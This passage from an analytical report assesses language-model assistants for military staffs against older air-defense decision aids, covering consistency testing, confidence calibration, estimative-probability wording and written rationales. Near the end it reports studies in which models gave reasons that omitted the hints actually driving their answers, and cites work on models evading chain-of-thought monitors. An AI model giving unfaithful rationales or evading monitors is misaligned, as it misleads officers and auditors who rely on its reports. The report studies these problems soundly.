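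Chauvin and colleagues followed 189 model services from ten companies for more than four months. They detected likely changes at a yearly rate of 2.2 per service at Fireworks, 1.3 at Microsoft's Azure and 0.8 at Chutes. Their method can't show whether a change made the answers worse, and it also reacts to new hardware or software. But some possible causes are plainly relevant to accuracy. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists further training, storing the model's numbers at lower precision, replacing the model with a smaller one trained to imitate it, and rewriting its standing instructions. Chauvin and colleagues note that someone altered the instructions of the Grok chatbot on the social network X three times in 2025. xAI blamed two of these incidents on rogue employees and the third on a bad update. Maven's users now work with a different version of Grok from the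 public one involved in these incidents.

A new release of Patriot software has a version number, and the Army can test it before crews depend on it. Hegseth's rule on fielding new models within 30 days already means frequent announced replacements, and unannounced changes would add to these. Monitoring for unannounced changes would cost about 14 cents a year per model at the prices Chauvin and colleagues used. It requires the service to return token probabilities. Only 23% of the services they could reach on one large marketplace did so, but a military customer could require it in the contract.

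### Narrow tasks, human analysts and radar

A single reliability figure is easiest to justify for narrow tasks. If every officer must use the same fixed prompt, variation between prompts no longer matters, and 100 test questions count as close to 100 independent ones for that prompt. Results on narrow tasks also vary less. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) ran a project management exam five times per model and prompt, and the standard deviation of the scores never exceeded 0.6 points. Total scores can stay steady even when individual answers change between runs, because the changes can cancel out, and the study warns that a model may be consistently wrong. But a staff that wants to extract dates and unit names from reports can probably get a usable figure.

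A language model's answers become less consistent as questions become more open-ended. *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026) asked DeepSeek the same 44 questions about one research paper eight times. Answers to descriptive questions, such as which data the researchers used, had an average similarity of 0.75, compared with 0.66 across all answers. Answers to explanatory questions varied more than the descriptive ones. Military staffs ask both kinds of question, and the explanatory ones tend to matter more to a commander.

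Repeating a yes-or-no question and taking the majority answer makes a model more accurate on questions it usually gets right and less accurate on questions it usually gets wrong. If errors are independent, the majority of five runs will be right 94% of the time when each run has an 80% chance of being right, but only 32% of the time when each run has a 40% chance. Officers would need to know which kind of question they were asking before relying on the majority answer.

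A fixed prompt also controls only the start of a long exchange. In Drinkall's simulated crises, the models chose strikes that would cause more civilian harm in the late turns than in the early ones, with the average rising from 16.5 to 27.7 on Drinkall's own scale. Some of this rise may have come from the simulated wars getting worse, but a test of first answers alone would have missed it.

Defenders of staff assistants can fairly object that people are inconsistent too. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) reviews a century of research on examiners. In one British examination for physicians, examiner strictness alone changed about one pass-or-fail result in 25, and in a computing study, 28 graders who shared a marking guide barely agreed. Models are sometimes more consistent. In the *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), people gave the same answers to paraphrased questions about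 values roughly 85% of the time, while one model did so 90% of the time and eight others did so every time. The people in these studies were graders and survey respondents, so any comparison between models and trained intelligence analysts remains a guess. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models'.

Human inconsistency can make errors easier to notice. When ten analysts word a problem in ten ways, their errors are partly independent, and they can see where they disagree. If all ten paste the same template into the same model, their answers look like a consensus even though they are not independent.

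Radar aids never had a single reliability figure that held in all conditions either, as Patriot's trouble with unusual situations showed. But an engineer can list the things that upset a radar classifier, such as jamming, clutter and unfamiliar flight paths, and vary them one at a time. A tester can't do this as thoroughly for a language model, because its conditions include every sentence an officer might type. The older advice to match reliance to a known error rate still makes sense for an assistant with a fixed prompt, a narrow task and a frozen version, but for open questions a commander can at best know a range of error rates.

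A consistency test could measure that range. The test office would collect, say, 100 questions with known answers and 20 wordings of each from serving officers, then ask the model each version five times. It would report the average accuracy, the accuracy under the worst wording, and the share of questions the model answered the same way every time. Rosen and Anderson-Samways ask for acquisition standards on reliability. Under the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, a Pentagon team is already working on a standard way to assess AI models, and it could adopt such a test.

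Most of the work is grading. The design produces 10,000 answers for each version of a model. A program can mark names and dates, but if an officer needs two minutes to judge each prose answer, grading all 10,000 takes about 330 hours, or eight weeks for one person. If a rule calls for fielding new models within 30 days, a staff would need at least two full-time graders for each model, or a much smaller test.

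## Stated confidence compared with graded alarms

When an aid's reliability varies from one question to the next, an officer needs to know how far to trust the current answer. Likelihood alarms address this with several grades, each based on a measurement and tied to a range of probability that the threat is real. A language model's statement that an attack is "highly likely" or that it is 90% sure resembles such a grade, but it is sampled text like the rest of the answer.

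### How thresholds make the grades

Suppose software combines a track's speed, height and heading into one threat score. Hostile tracks tend to score higher than harmless ones, but the two groups overlap, so any alarm threshold will misclassify some tracks. An ordinary alarm has one threshold, while a likelihood alarm has two or more and gives each band of scores its own color or message.

The rarity of threats makes the extra thresholds worthwhile. Take 10,000 tracks, of which 1 in 100 is hostile, and an alarm with a 95% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate. It sounds for 95 of the 100 hostile tracks and for 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so the probability that an alarm is right is

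$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.01}{0.95 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.99} \approx 0.16.$$

The designer can add a second, higher threshold to the same score. If the scores of hostile and harmless tracks follow bell curves of equal width, this threshold can be placed so that 61 hostile tracks and only 13 harmless ones lie above it. Those 74 get a red alarm, which is right 82% of the time. The other 34 hostile tracks and 482 harmless ones get an amber warning, which is right about 7% of the time. The sensor is no better than before, but an operator who used to face 590 identical alarms now knows which 74 to look at first. The drawback is that about a third of the hostile tracks now get the amber warning, which is easier to ignore.

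The percentages hold only while hostile tracks stay equally rare. If 1 track in 10 is hostile, the same red alarm is right 98% of the time and the same amber warning is right 43% of the time. A crew that has learned on quiet nights to ignore amber warnings would make a serious mistake by ignoring them in a raid.

### What graded alarms did for operators

In 1988 Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz had people do a tracking task while watching four numbers for signs of a "signal", with an automated monitor reporting how likely a signal was. They found that likelihood displays can help people divide their attention between tasks and need not add to their workload. The experiment had only four participants, so it showed little more than that the idea deserved further testing.

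In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk (2014) gave 44 students two tasks in a simulated chemical plant. The students ordered chemicals, which required subtracting three-digit numbers under time pressure, and decided within five seconds whether to repair a container, using only the alarm. Thirty of every hundred containers were faulty. The study compared three alarm systems that distinguished faulty containers from sound ones equally well. Each raised 68 alerts per hundred containers, but they divided those alerts differently.

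| Alarm system | Alert | Number of alerts | Share that were right | Alerts participants acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One grade | Red | 68 | 43% | 38 |
| Two grades | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Yellow | 52 | 29% | 12 |
| Three grades | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Amber | 18 | 50% | 12 |
| | Yellow | 34 | 18% | 1 |

Participants made fewer wrong decisions with two grades than with one, and fewer still with three. The gain came from fewer unnecessary repairs, and they missed about as many faulty containers as before. They did no better at ordering chemicals, although an earlier experiment with the same plant had found a gain. The third grade may have added less than it seems, because people treated yellow almost as an all-clear, and a single alarm with a higher threshold might have done as well. The payment rules encouraged people to treat yellow this way, since a missed fault and a needless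 repair each lost them two points. An air-defense crew cannot dismiss doubtful tracks at so little risk and has to check them. In the earlier experiment, people did best when they had a graded alarm and could also open the underlying data.

The participants knew how reliable each color was because they had practiced on 100 containers, with a sound after every wrong decision, and the researchers had then told them the true percentages. An officer who reads "highly likely" in a model's answer has usually had no such practice and seen no such percentages.

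### Three ways to get a confidence figure from a model

The first method is to display the probability that the model computes for its next word, such as 67% for "hostile". This requires no extra computation, but the figure is the probability of a word, and a model that could express the same judgment in five ways splits its probability among them. Many commercial services also hide these numbers.

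One way to estimate a language model's confidence is to ask it the same question ten times and report the share of answers that agree. This method needs no access to the model's internals, but it takes ten times as much computation and cannot detect an error that every run repeats.

The third is to ask the model how sure it is. Its answer is generated text and may have little to do with what the model has computed. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model's internal numbers contain a well-calibrated estimate of whether its answer is right, and that this estimate is almost unrelated to the confidence it writes down. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes small models that report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong, and finds that their token probabilities separate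 right answers from wrong ones much better. But the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) cites work in which the stated confidence of models trained on human ratings was more reliable than their token probabilities. A staff would have to test which source works for its own model, and with a closed commercial product it may have only the last two.

### Calibration and its measurement

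A confidence figure is calibrated if it matches the share of answers that prove correct. Of all the answers that carry "80%", 80 in 100 should be right. The standard measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error. An evaluator sorts answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers:

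$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\right|$$

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. Its stated confidence is 95% on 60 of them, and 48 of those answers are correct, which is 80%, a gap of 15 points. Its stated confidence is 60% on the other 40, and 26 of those are correct, which is 65%, a gap of 5 points. The expected calibration error is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5, or 11 points.

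A confidence figure can have a low calibration error without being useful. An alarm that marked every one of the 10,000 tracks "1% hostile" would be perfectly calibrated but would not help the operator pick out the hostile ones. *CALIBER* (2026) separates calibration from discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination is commonly measured by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect separation. On the bell-curve assumption, the chemical-plant alarms would score about 0.89.

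The Brier score combines the two qualities. It is the average of $(p-y)^2$, where $p$ is the stated confidence and $y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lower score is better.

### How recent models score

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, and they were right 79% of the time. That average gap is tolerable, but the models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists also find in people. In one test, a model had to guess a person's age at death from their sex and current age, then estimate the probability that its guess was within a given number of years. When the guess had to be within one year, the models' stated chance of success was 34.2%, and the true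 chance was 9.6%. On this test, the models that reason at length before answering had an average calibration error of 3.7 points, against 15 for the others.

Hard questions matter most to a staff, because nobody needs a confidence figure for a unit's home base. Hard questions also resemble the raid in the alarm example. A table of what "90%" means, based on easy questions, becomes inaccurate when the questions get harder.

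The best of the later models improve on earlier ones, but the weaker ones do not always. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang et al., 2026) tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions, some of them unanswerable without having been at a certain place on a certain day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best (lowest) Brier scores, both 0.103, about the same as the 0.105 scored by a volunteer with internet access and a minute per question. Guessing at random among the four options and always stating 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five models did worse than that. The worst, at 0.367, was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, although it was among the newest. It gave nearly all its answers a confidence of either about 25% or between 80% and 100%. Its score was more than three times that of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, a larger model from the same company, so a staff that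 switches to the smaller one to save money may not know that the stated percentages now mean something different.

### "Highly likely"

Intelligence agencies have worried about probability words for 75 years. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's office of estimates, recalled a 1951 estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Kent had meant about a 65 percent chance, but when he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent. In 1976, according to a CIA history, the Defense Intelligence Agency experimented with printing percentages in two of its main product lines. The National Intelligence University notes that the flawed 2002 estimate on Iraqi weapons used confidence language without explaining it, and that Congress responded in 2004 by requiring checks on how analysts express uncertainty.

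The present rule is part of Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. An analyst who gives a likelihood must take the term from one of two columns and is strongly discouraged from mixing them:

| First set | Second set | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
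| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

"Highly likely" is in neither column. Software can easily restrict a model to the seven terms by rejecting any others. It is much harder to establish whether the events a model calls "very likely" happen 80% to 95% of the time, and nobody appears to have published a test of this on intelligence questions.

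The closest research tests what models take probability words to mean. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) asked 19 models to turn eleven such expressions into numbers. All the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do, but gave most of them somewhat higher values. The gap was largest for "possible", which models put at about 51% and people at about 37%. The directive's list leaves out "possible" with good reason, because people disagree about it more than about any other common term. In a second test, a model turned a number into a word and later turned the word back into a number. The most advanced models returned a number close to the original, while a few models did no better than chance. These results improve on those from 2024, when *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024)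 found that GPT-4 differed from people on 12 of 17 phrases, by 15 points for "likely".

A model can understand "likely" as people do and still use it for claims that are right half the time. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, tested this by giving each phrase the number people attach to it and checking whether the numbers predicted correct answers. The numbers predicted better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set, and worse than chance in the eighth, GPT-4o on school mathematics.

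The directive also forbids analysts to put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because likelihood is about the event and confidence is about the evidence behind the judgment. An analyst might base the judgment "The bridge will probably hold" on an engineer's survey or on one blurred photograph. When a model gives only "70%", a reader can't tell whether the figure is a likelihood or a confidence level.

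### How readers take the wording

Most language-model answers don't include a percentage, so readers judge how likely they are to be right from the prose. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o with short explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The readers overestimated the models' accuracy and could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60. The models' internal probabilities for the same answers reached 0.75 to 0.78, so some information about likely errors did not reach the readers.

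Longer explanations made readers more confident regardless of the quality of the reasons given, but no better at spotting errors. Stated confidence worked like a graded alarm, with readers trusting "I am not sure" least, "I am somewhat sure" more and "I am sure" most. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings for answers whose wording happened to match the model's internal probability, readers' judgments of the model improved. They did this analysis afterwards and did not test it on new readers. Matching the wording to the probability also did not help people answer the questions correctly, because most knew too little to supply a better answer when they doubted the model's. An intelligence analyst with other sources could check a doubtful answer against them.

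### Making a usable grade

The simplest repair changes the confidence shown to the reader without changing the model. An evaluator collects answers whose correctness is known, groups them by stated confidence, and replaces each stated value with its group's accuracy. If answers marked "90%" were right 70% of the time, the screen shows 70%. Duan and colleagues do this for confidence expressed in words, using an algorithm that gives each phrase the number that best predicts whether answers containing it are correct. From a single answer, the algorithm predicted errors about as well as methods that ask the model repeatedly. The alarm researchers used a very similar approach when they told their students that red was right 88% of the time.

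Rescaling corrects the numbers but cannot create a distinction that the model did not make. If right and wrong answers both carry "95%", they will both carry the corrected figure. Training can go further, at least in principle. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes a calibration reward, which counters the usual incentive to guess. One version adds a penalty of $(c-z)^2$, where $c$ is the stated confidence and $z$ is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. For a model that is right with probability $p$, the average penalty is

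$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = (c-p)^2 + p(1-p),$$

which is smallest when $c$ equals $p$. Honesty is the best policy, and a model that claims 95% when its chance is 60% pays for the difference.

Training can reward a confidence value only if the model tries it. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three small open models stated confidence below 50% for fewer than 5% of their answers, even among the wrong ones. The calibration reward lowered one model's calibration error but did not improve its discrimination, meaning its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Between an easier and a harder set of mathematics problems, its accuracy fell by 39.1% but its average confidence fell by only 9.7%. The researchers' remedy is to show the model examples first, spread evenly over the whole range of confidence.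 The target for each example is halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the result for that answer, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Calibration and discrimination then both improved under five training methods. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) likewise reports that after calibration training most of a model's remaining errors carried low confidence.

Even a mediocre confidence signal would help an officer find errors. Suppose that an assistant gets 800 of 1,000 answers right, and that its confidence separates right from wrong with an AUROC of 0.75, as the internal probabilities of GPT-3.5 did. On the bell-curve assumption, a threshold that marks half of the wrong answers as doubtful also marks 136 right ones. An officer who checked those 236 answers would find 100 errors, against about 47 in a random 236. The 764 unmarked answers would still contain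 the other 100 errors, an error rate of 13% compared with 20% overall.

The evidence for trained or rescaled confidence grades is therefore good where the answers can be looked up, as in the examination questions, trivia and mathematics used in the research, but it weakens quickly elsewhere. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) found no system in its review that fully met the standard for finished intelligence, which includes calibrated confidence, and no study of whether AI support led to better decisions. CSET points out that a question such as "What will the enemy do?" has uncertainty that no aid can remove. Confidence can still be calibrated for such questions, as it is in weather forecasting, but forecasters learn every day whether it rained. A staff may wait months to learn what an enemy intended and be using a different model by then.

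Measuring the accuracy of each grade takes a modest amount of work for narrow tasks. Estimating one grade's accuracy to within three percentage points, when the true figure is near 90%, takes about 385 checked answers. Three grades need about 1,150, which one person could check in a week at two minutes each. Somebody would have to repeat the work for each kind of task and each new version of the model.

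The confidence grade must also stay attached to the claim. A red light on a radar console goes out when the track does, but a sentence marked "55%" can lose its number when someone pastes it into a briefing. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that AI may create false confidence in the information that reaches leaders, who may not know that AI shaped what they read. He wants explicit disclosure whenever generative AI contributes to assessments behind nuclear options.

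## Whether written reasons help or mislead

A confidence percentage shows an officer how far to trust an answer but gives no reasons for it. A language model will also write fluent reasons for almost anything it recommends. Drinkall worries about how persuasive these reasons are, while Rosen and Anderson-Samways want them kept for audit. Air-defense researchers worked on explanation from the 1980s onward, but they mostly explained machines whose reasoning they had written themselves.

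### Explanations that retraced the rules

Hawley (1994), in *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense*, wrote that much of the logic in Patriot and Missile Minder was "hard-coded in software and not apparent to operators". He planned a simulator in which operators would see the rules, divide them between themselves and the machine, and adjust them during a battle. The contract ended for lack of funds before his team finished the simulator.

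The Navy got further with a program that monitored the tracks around a command ship, which Gadbois (1988) describes in *Alerting, Explanation, and Knowledge Acquisition for a Naval Threat Assessment Expert System*. An officer could define an event worth a warning, such as two platforms of the same category due to pass within 200 nautical miles. When the event occurred, the program displayed each condition beside the track data that met it. The program also drew conclusions from its own rules and recorded the data and rules behind each one. It explained a conclusion by tracing back through that record, so an officer who disagreed could find the bad rule or datum. If a datum later proved false, the program withdrew every conclusion that had no other support.

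Gadbois also considered showing the user "some other reasoning sequence that could have resulted in the same conclusion". This would help when the real reasoning was too abstract for the user to follow, but Gadbois's main objection was that programmers would have to write everything twice. A worse drawback is that an officer who checks the substitute and finds it sound has learned nothing about flaws in the original reasoning. A language model's explanation of its own answer can be such a substitute, and the reader cannot tell whether it is.

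Irandoust and Benaskeur, of Canada's defense research agency, wanted to overcome operators' reluctance to trust an aid that matched weapons to threats. Their aid would present its data and results as an argument, to convince the operator that its recommendation rested on sound reasoning. An argument that persuades operators to follow good advice they would otherwise reject may also persuade them to follow bad advice, which is Drinkall's worry.

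### The Navy's evidence list

After the Vincennes shootdown, the Navy started the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) program, which produced a prototype display for a captain and the officer who directs the ship's weapons. Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, distinguish a "command" display, which tells the user what to do, from a "status" display, which shows what is known about the situation. A captain who gets only an order to engage has to work out the reasons for it before being willing to act on it.

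The TADMUS display had a window called Basis for Assessment. It listed the evidence for and against the system's view of a track, and the assumptions a captain had to accept to agree with that view. For example, treating a track as a threat might mean assuming that it carried a weapon, and a captain who saw that assumption could send a friendly aircraft to look. The window also showed which data were missing. Hutchins and colleagues cite a 1988 study in which displays that spelled out the uncertainty about enemy positions made Army intelligence analysts less likely to see only what confirmed their view.

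Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, tested an early version of the system with eight expert Navy teams. Each team ran two crowded, ambiguous peacekeeping scenarios with the display and two without. With the display, teams picked out more of the critical tracks early and midway through a scenario and were more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats. Officers said the evidence list helped substantially when the data conflicted and they had time to read it.

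This is good evidence for the display as a whole but weak evidence for the list, because the researchers could not measure the windows separately. They also did not report what teams did when the system's assessment was wrong, which is the case that matters for over-reliance. In *Air Threat Assessment* (2002), Liebhaber and Feher wrote that the threat-assessment ideas behind the list had received "minimal" investigation, and that officers thought the algorithm for ranking threats was too simple.

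The officers also relied on reasons less than a designer might hope. In the analysis behind the display, 87% of the exchanges about sizing up a situation involved matching it to something the officers had seen before, and only 12% involved building a story to explain the facts. Officers also found the text-heavy windows harder to use than the graphic ones. Staff officers have more time to read than the crew of a ship's combat center, but they may face a similar mismatch. Morteza Dehghani, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told Defense One that models' step-by-step style can discourage experienced analysts from using the intuition that catches rare exceptions.

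### Explaining an awkward fact away

Leonard Adelman's experiments, the other main air-defense work in this area, concern the operator's reasoning more than the machine's. Adelman and colleagues (1993), in *Real-Time Expert-System Interfaces, Cognitive-Processes, and Task-Performance*, found that operators did better when they could write rules for the system themselves, but the gain was smaller than expected. An interface that directed their attention to the most critical cases made them worse at the less critical ones that also needed a person.

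The result most relevant to staff assistants appears in *Examining the Effect of Information Sequence* (Adelman and Bresnick, 1995). Under some conditions, Patriot officers in simulators at Fort Bliss reportedly identified a track differently, and took different action against it, when they received the same facts in a different order. In a talk on this research, *Demonstrating the Effect of Context on the Information Processing*, Adelman said that the direction of the error depends on whether officers can explain away the latest fact. They stay with their first impression if they can, and otherwise the latest fact dominates.

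If a track answers the electronic challenge correctly and then leaves its assigned corridor, an officer who thinks of an innocent reason, such as a damaged aircraft taking the short way home, will go on treating it as friendly. Liebhaber and Feher saw the same habit in Navy crews. When a fact did not fit the kind of aircraft the crews had in mind, they supplied an explanation for it about 36% of the time, and there was no sign that they ever changed their minds about the kind of aircraft.

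Those officers had to think up their own excuses under time pressure, but a staff assistant can write one in seconds for any fact, to support either conclusion. An analyst who asks why a suspect ship has an innocent manifest will get a paragraph on how smugglers forge manifests, and everything in it may be true. Air-defense research had identified people's tendency to explain away evidence that doesn't fit. It had no reason to consider an aid that could write a new explanation for any fact, since the TADMUS list could offer only the explanations its designers had stored.

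### A rationale is not a record

Gadbois's program could hardly display a false account of its reasoning, because it displayed the same record it had used. A language model has no such record in words, and its explanation is sampled text, like its answer. Reasons written after the answer cannot have produced it, while reasoning written first does affect what follows. Even then, other parts of the input can affect the answer without appearing in the written steps.

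Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reports what led to the answer. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) tested faithfulness by giving models worked multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always option A, then asking a new question. The models became more likely to choose A and wrote plausible arguments for it that did not mention the pattern. Biases of this sort cut accuracy by as much as 36% on a set of 13 tasks.

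Those models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, are obsolete, but models that reason at length have the same fault. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) asked models questions with and without a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that a professor favored one option. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's did 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length is not evidence that a model has disclosed what influenced its answer.

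A staff officer's prompt contains many hints. If an analyst asks whether a ship might be carrying nuclear components, the question itself may influence the model's answer, while the written reasons cite only the manifest and the intercepts. An auditor reading those reasons a year later would probably conclude that the model had based its answer on the documents.

*When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025), however, argues that written reasoning is far more revealing when a task is too hard for the model to do without it. Planning to move a brigade by road requires adding distances and fuel, and a model that writes out the sums has probably used them. A judgment about intent requires no such steps, so the reasons a model gives for it deserve less trust. Rosen and Anderson-Samways' audit trail would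 therefore be most useful for logistics and least useful for judgments about intent, which can start wars.

A model's written reasons are useful as claims to check, even though they are nearly useless as evidence of how the model reached its answer. A rationale that misstates that process can still be a good argument. If a model's rationale is that a bridge will not bear tanks because its rated load is 40 tons, an officer can look up the rating, and it makes no difference whether the rating influenced the model's answer.

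### Wrong advice with reasons attached

People don't check an AI's written reasons carefully enough to catch its errors reliably. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), people recruited online judged whether reviews were positive or negative and answered law-school admission questions, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The AI's answers improved their results, but adding explanations brought no further improvement, because explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

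That study predates chatbots and used simpler explanations, some of which were just highlighted words. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked the same question about language models in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They watched 16 people think aloud while using a chatbot, then ran an experiment with 308. Explanations again raised reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. Steyvers and colleagues similarly found that longer explanations raise readers' confidence without helping them spot errors.

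Whether this is bad depends on how often the aid is right and what a mistake costs. Suppose that reasons raise the acceptance of right advice from 80% to 90%, and of wrong advice from 50% to 65%. Let *q* be the share of advice that is right, and suppose that accepting a wrong recommendation does *c* times the harm of rejecting a right one. Reasons then do more good than harm if

$$0.10\,q > 0.15\,c\,(1-q).$$

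If wrongly accepting the aid's advice is as harmful as wrongly rejecting it, the rationale helps on balance when the aid is right more than 60% of the time. If a wrong acceptance is ten times as harmful, the aid must be right more than about 94% of the time. The acceptance figures behind these thresholds are invented, but they show why a rationale that helps with travel forms could do damage in targeting, even if officers respond to it the same way in both.

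*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), the Wharton study behind the phrase "cognitive surrender," measured the effect of having access to a chatbot. Shaw and Nave gave 1,372 people short puzzles whose first obvious answer is wrong, and secretly controlled whether the chatbot was right. Compared with people working alone, those with the chatbot scored about 25 percentage points higher when it was accurate and about 15 points lower when it erred. The pattern persisted under time pressure, and also when people were paid for right answers and told how they had done.

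The study's main results don't fully support Defense One's claim that users rely on the AI "even when they know it's wrong". Access to the chatbot raised participants' confidence, including after errors, which fits people missing a mistake better than noticing it and going along with it. This matters because permission to object helps only officers who have noticed an error, and the others need a way to see it. The study also doesn't isolate the effect of written reasons, because it compared having a chatbot with having none. It does show that participants accepted wrong answers they could have checked with simple arithmetic.

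### How persuasive the models are

In the largest study of the subject, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in Britain talk with 19 models about 707 political issues, then measured how far their opinions moved. Training models to be persuasive increased the effect by as much as 51%, and instructing them how to persuade increased it by up to 27%. Making the model larger or giving it personal details about the user mattered less. The models persuaded mainly by filling their replies with facts and evidence. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate, based on checks of more than 466,000 of their claims.

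Much of this persuasion research does not apply to a headquarters. The researchers told the models to persuade, whereas a staff officer asks for advice. The issues had no right answer, so a change of opinion was not an error, and the participants, members of the public at home, risked nothing by changing their minds. The size of the effect is therefore weak evidence of how many commanders a model would sway.

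How the persuasion worked is more worrying than the size of its effect. Dense, specific facts persuaded people, and a good staff paper also contains many of them, so an assistant can write this way without being told to persuade. If raters during training preferred answers full of specifics, the company may have unintentionally made the model somewhat more persuasive in the same way, though the study does not test this.

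Persuasion can also correct false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), about 2,200 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the drop lasted at least two months. A model that argued a commander out of a mistaken fixation would be doing a staff officer's job. But the commander would find sound and unsound arguments about equally pleasant to read, which would not help them tell the two apart.

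### When reasons helped people say no

Several experiments did find conditions in which people rejected more wrong answers. In Kim and colleagues' study, people relied less on incorrect answers when the chatbot supplied sources, and also when its explanation contained inconsistencies. Both gave readers a way to notice errors. Developers work to remove inconsistencies, though, and a model without them would also lack that safeguard.

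Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness — Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong*, had 80 online workers judge whether claims were true. Those who read ChatGPT's explanations worked faster than those who read passages from a search engine and were about as accurate overall, but they relied too much on the explanations when they were wrong. Showing people the model's arguments both for and against a claim reduced this over-reliance. However, they did no better with both arguments, or with explanations and search results together, than with search results alone.

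*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, by Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), offers the best account of why results differ, which is that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain by it. Across five studies with 731 participants, most of them solving mazes with an AI's help, explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer much easier to check. Higher pay for good performance also reduced it. A highlighted path through a maze is an ideal explanation because a person can trace it to see whether it is right, but a reader given only prose about an enemy's intentions can judge only whether it sounds right.

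Air-defense research had already found that people add most when they know something the machine doesn't. In *Human and Computer Task Allocation in Air Defense Systems*, Chinnis, Cohen and Bresnick (1985) had novices identify simulated aircraft with a computer that used four clues. Only the novices had a fifth clue. At low workloads, every arrangement that let the person take part beat the computer alone, but at high workloads the full benefit remained only when the computer sent the person the cases where its own clues conflicted most.

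These results favor the TADMUS list over the essay. The list separated evidence for and against, named the assumptions, and appeared beside displays where the crew could check its entries. A staff assistant can imitate this format by setting out the opposing evidence and linking each item to its source passage. The imitation is weaker, though, because a language model selects which evidence to list and may omit the most important opposing report, whereas the TADMUS software listed all the data it had used. Links help only if someone opens them, and legal research tools have cited real sources that did not support the sentences beside them.

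### A test on serving officers

None of the experiments with language models used military staff, and crowd workers judging trivia have little at stake and little knowledge to set against the model. An experiment on officers should start from old intelligence files whose outcome is known. Each officer would read 12 cases, with a recommendation from an assistant in each, and would accept it, reject it or ask for more information. The researchers would present three cases in each of four formats:

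| Format | What the officer sees with the recommendation |
|---|---|
| Bare answer | Nothing further |
| Rationale | The model's reasons in prose |
| Sources | Links to the passages the answer relies on |
| Evidence list | Evidence for and against, and assumptions, each with a link |

One recommendation in each group of three would be wrong, and officers could not predict which one. The source file would contain the information needed to find the error, so that every officer had a fair chance. Officers could open the file in all four formats, and the software would record whether they did and for how long.

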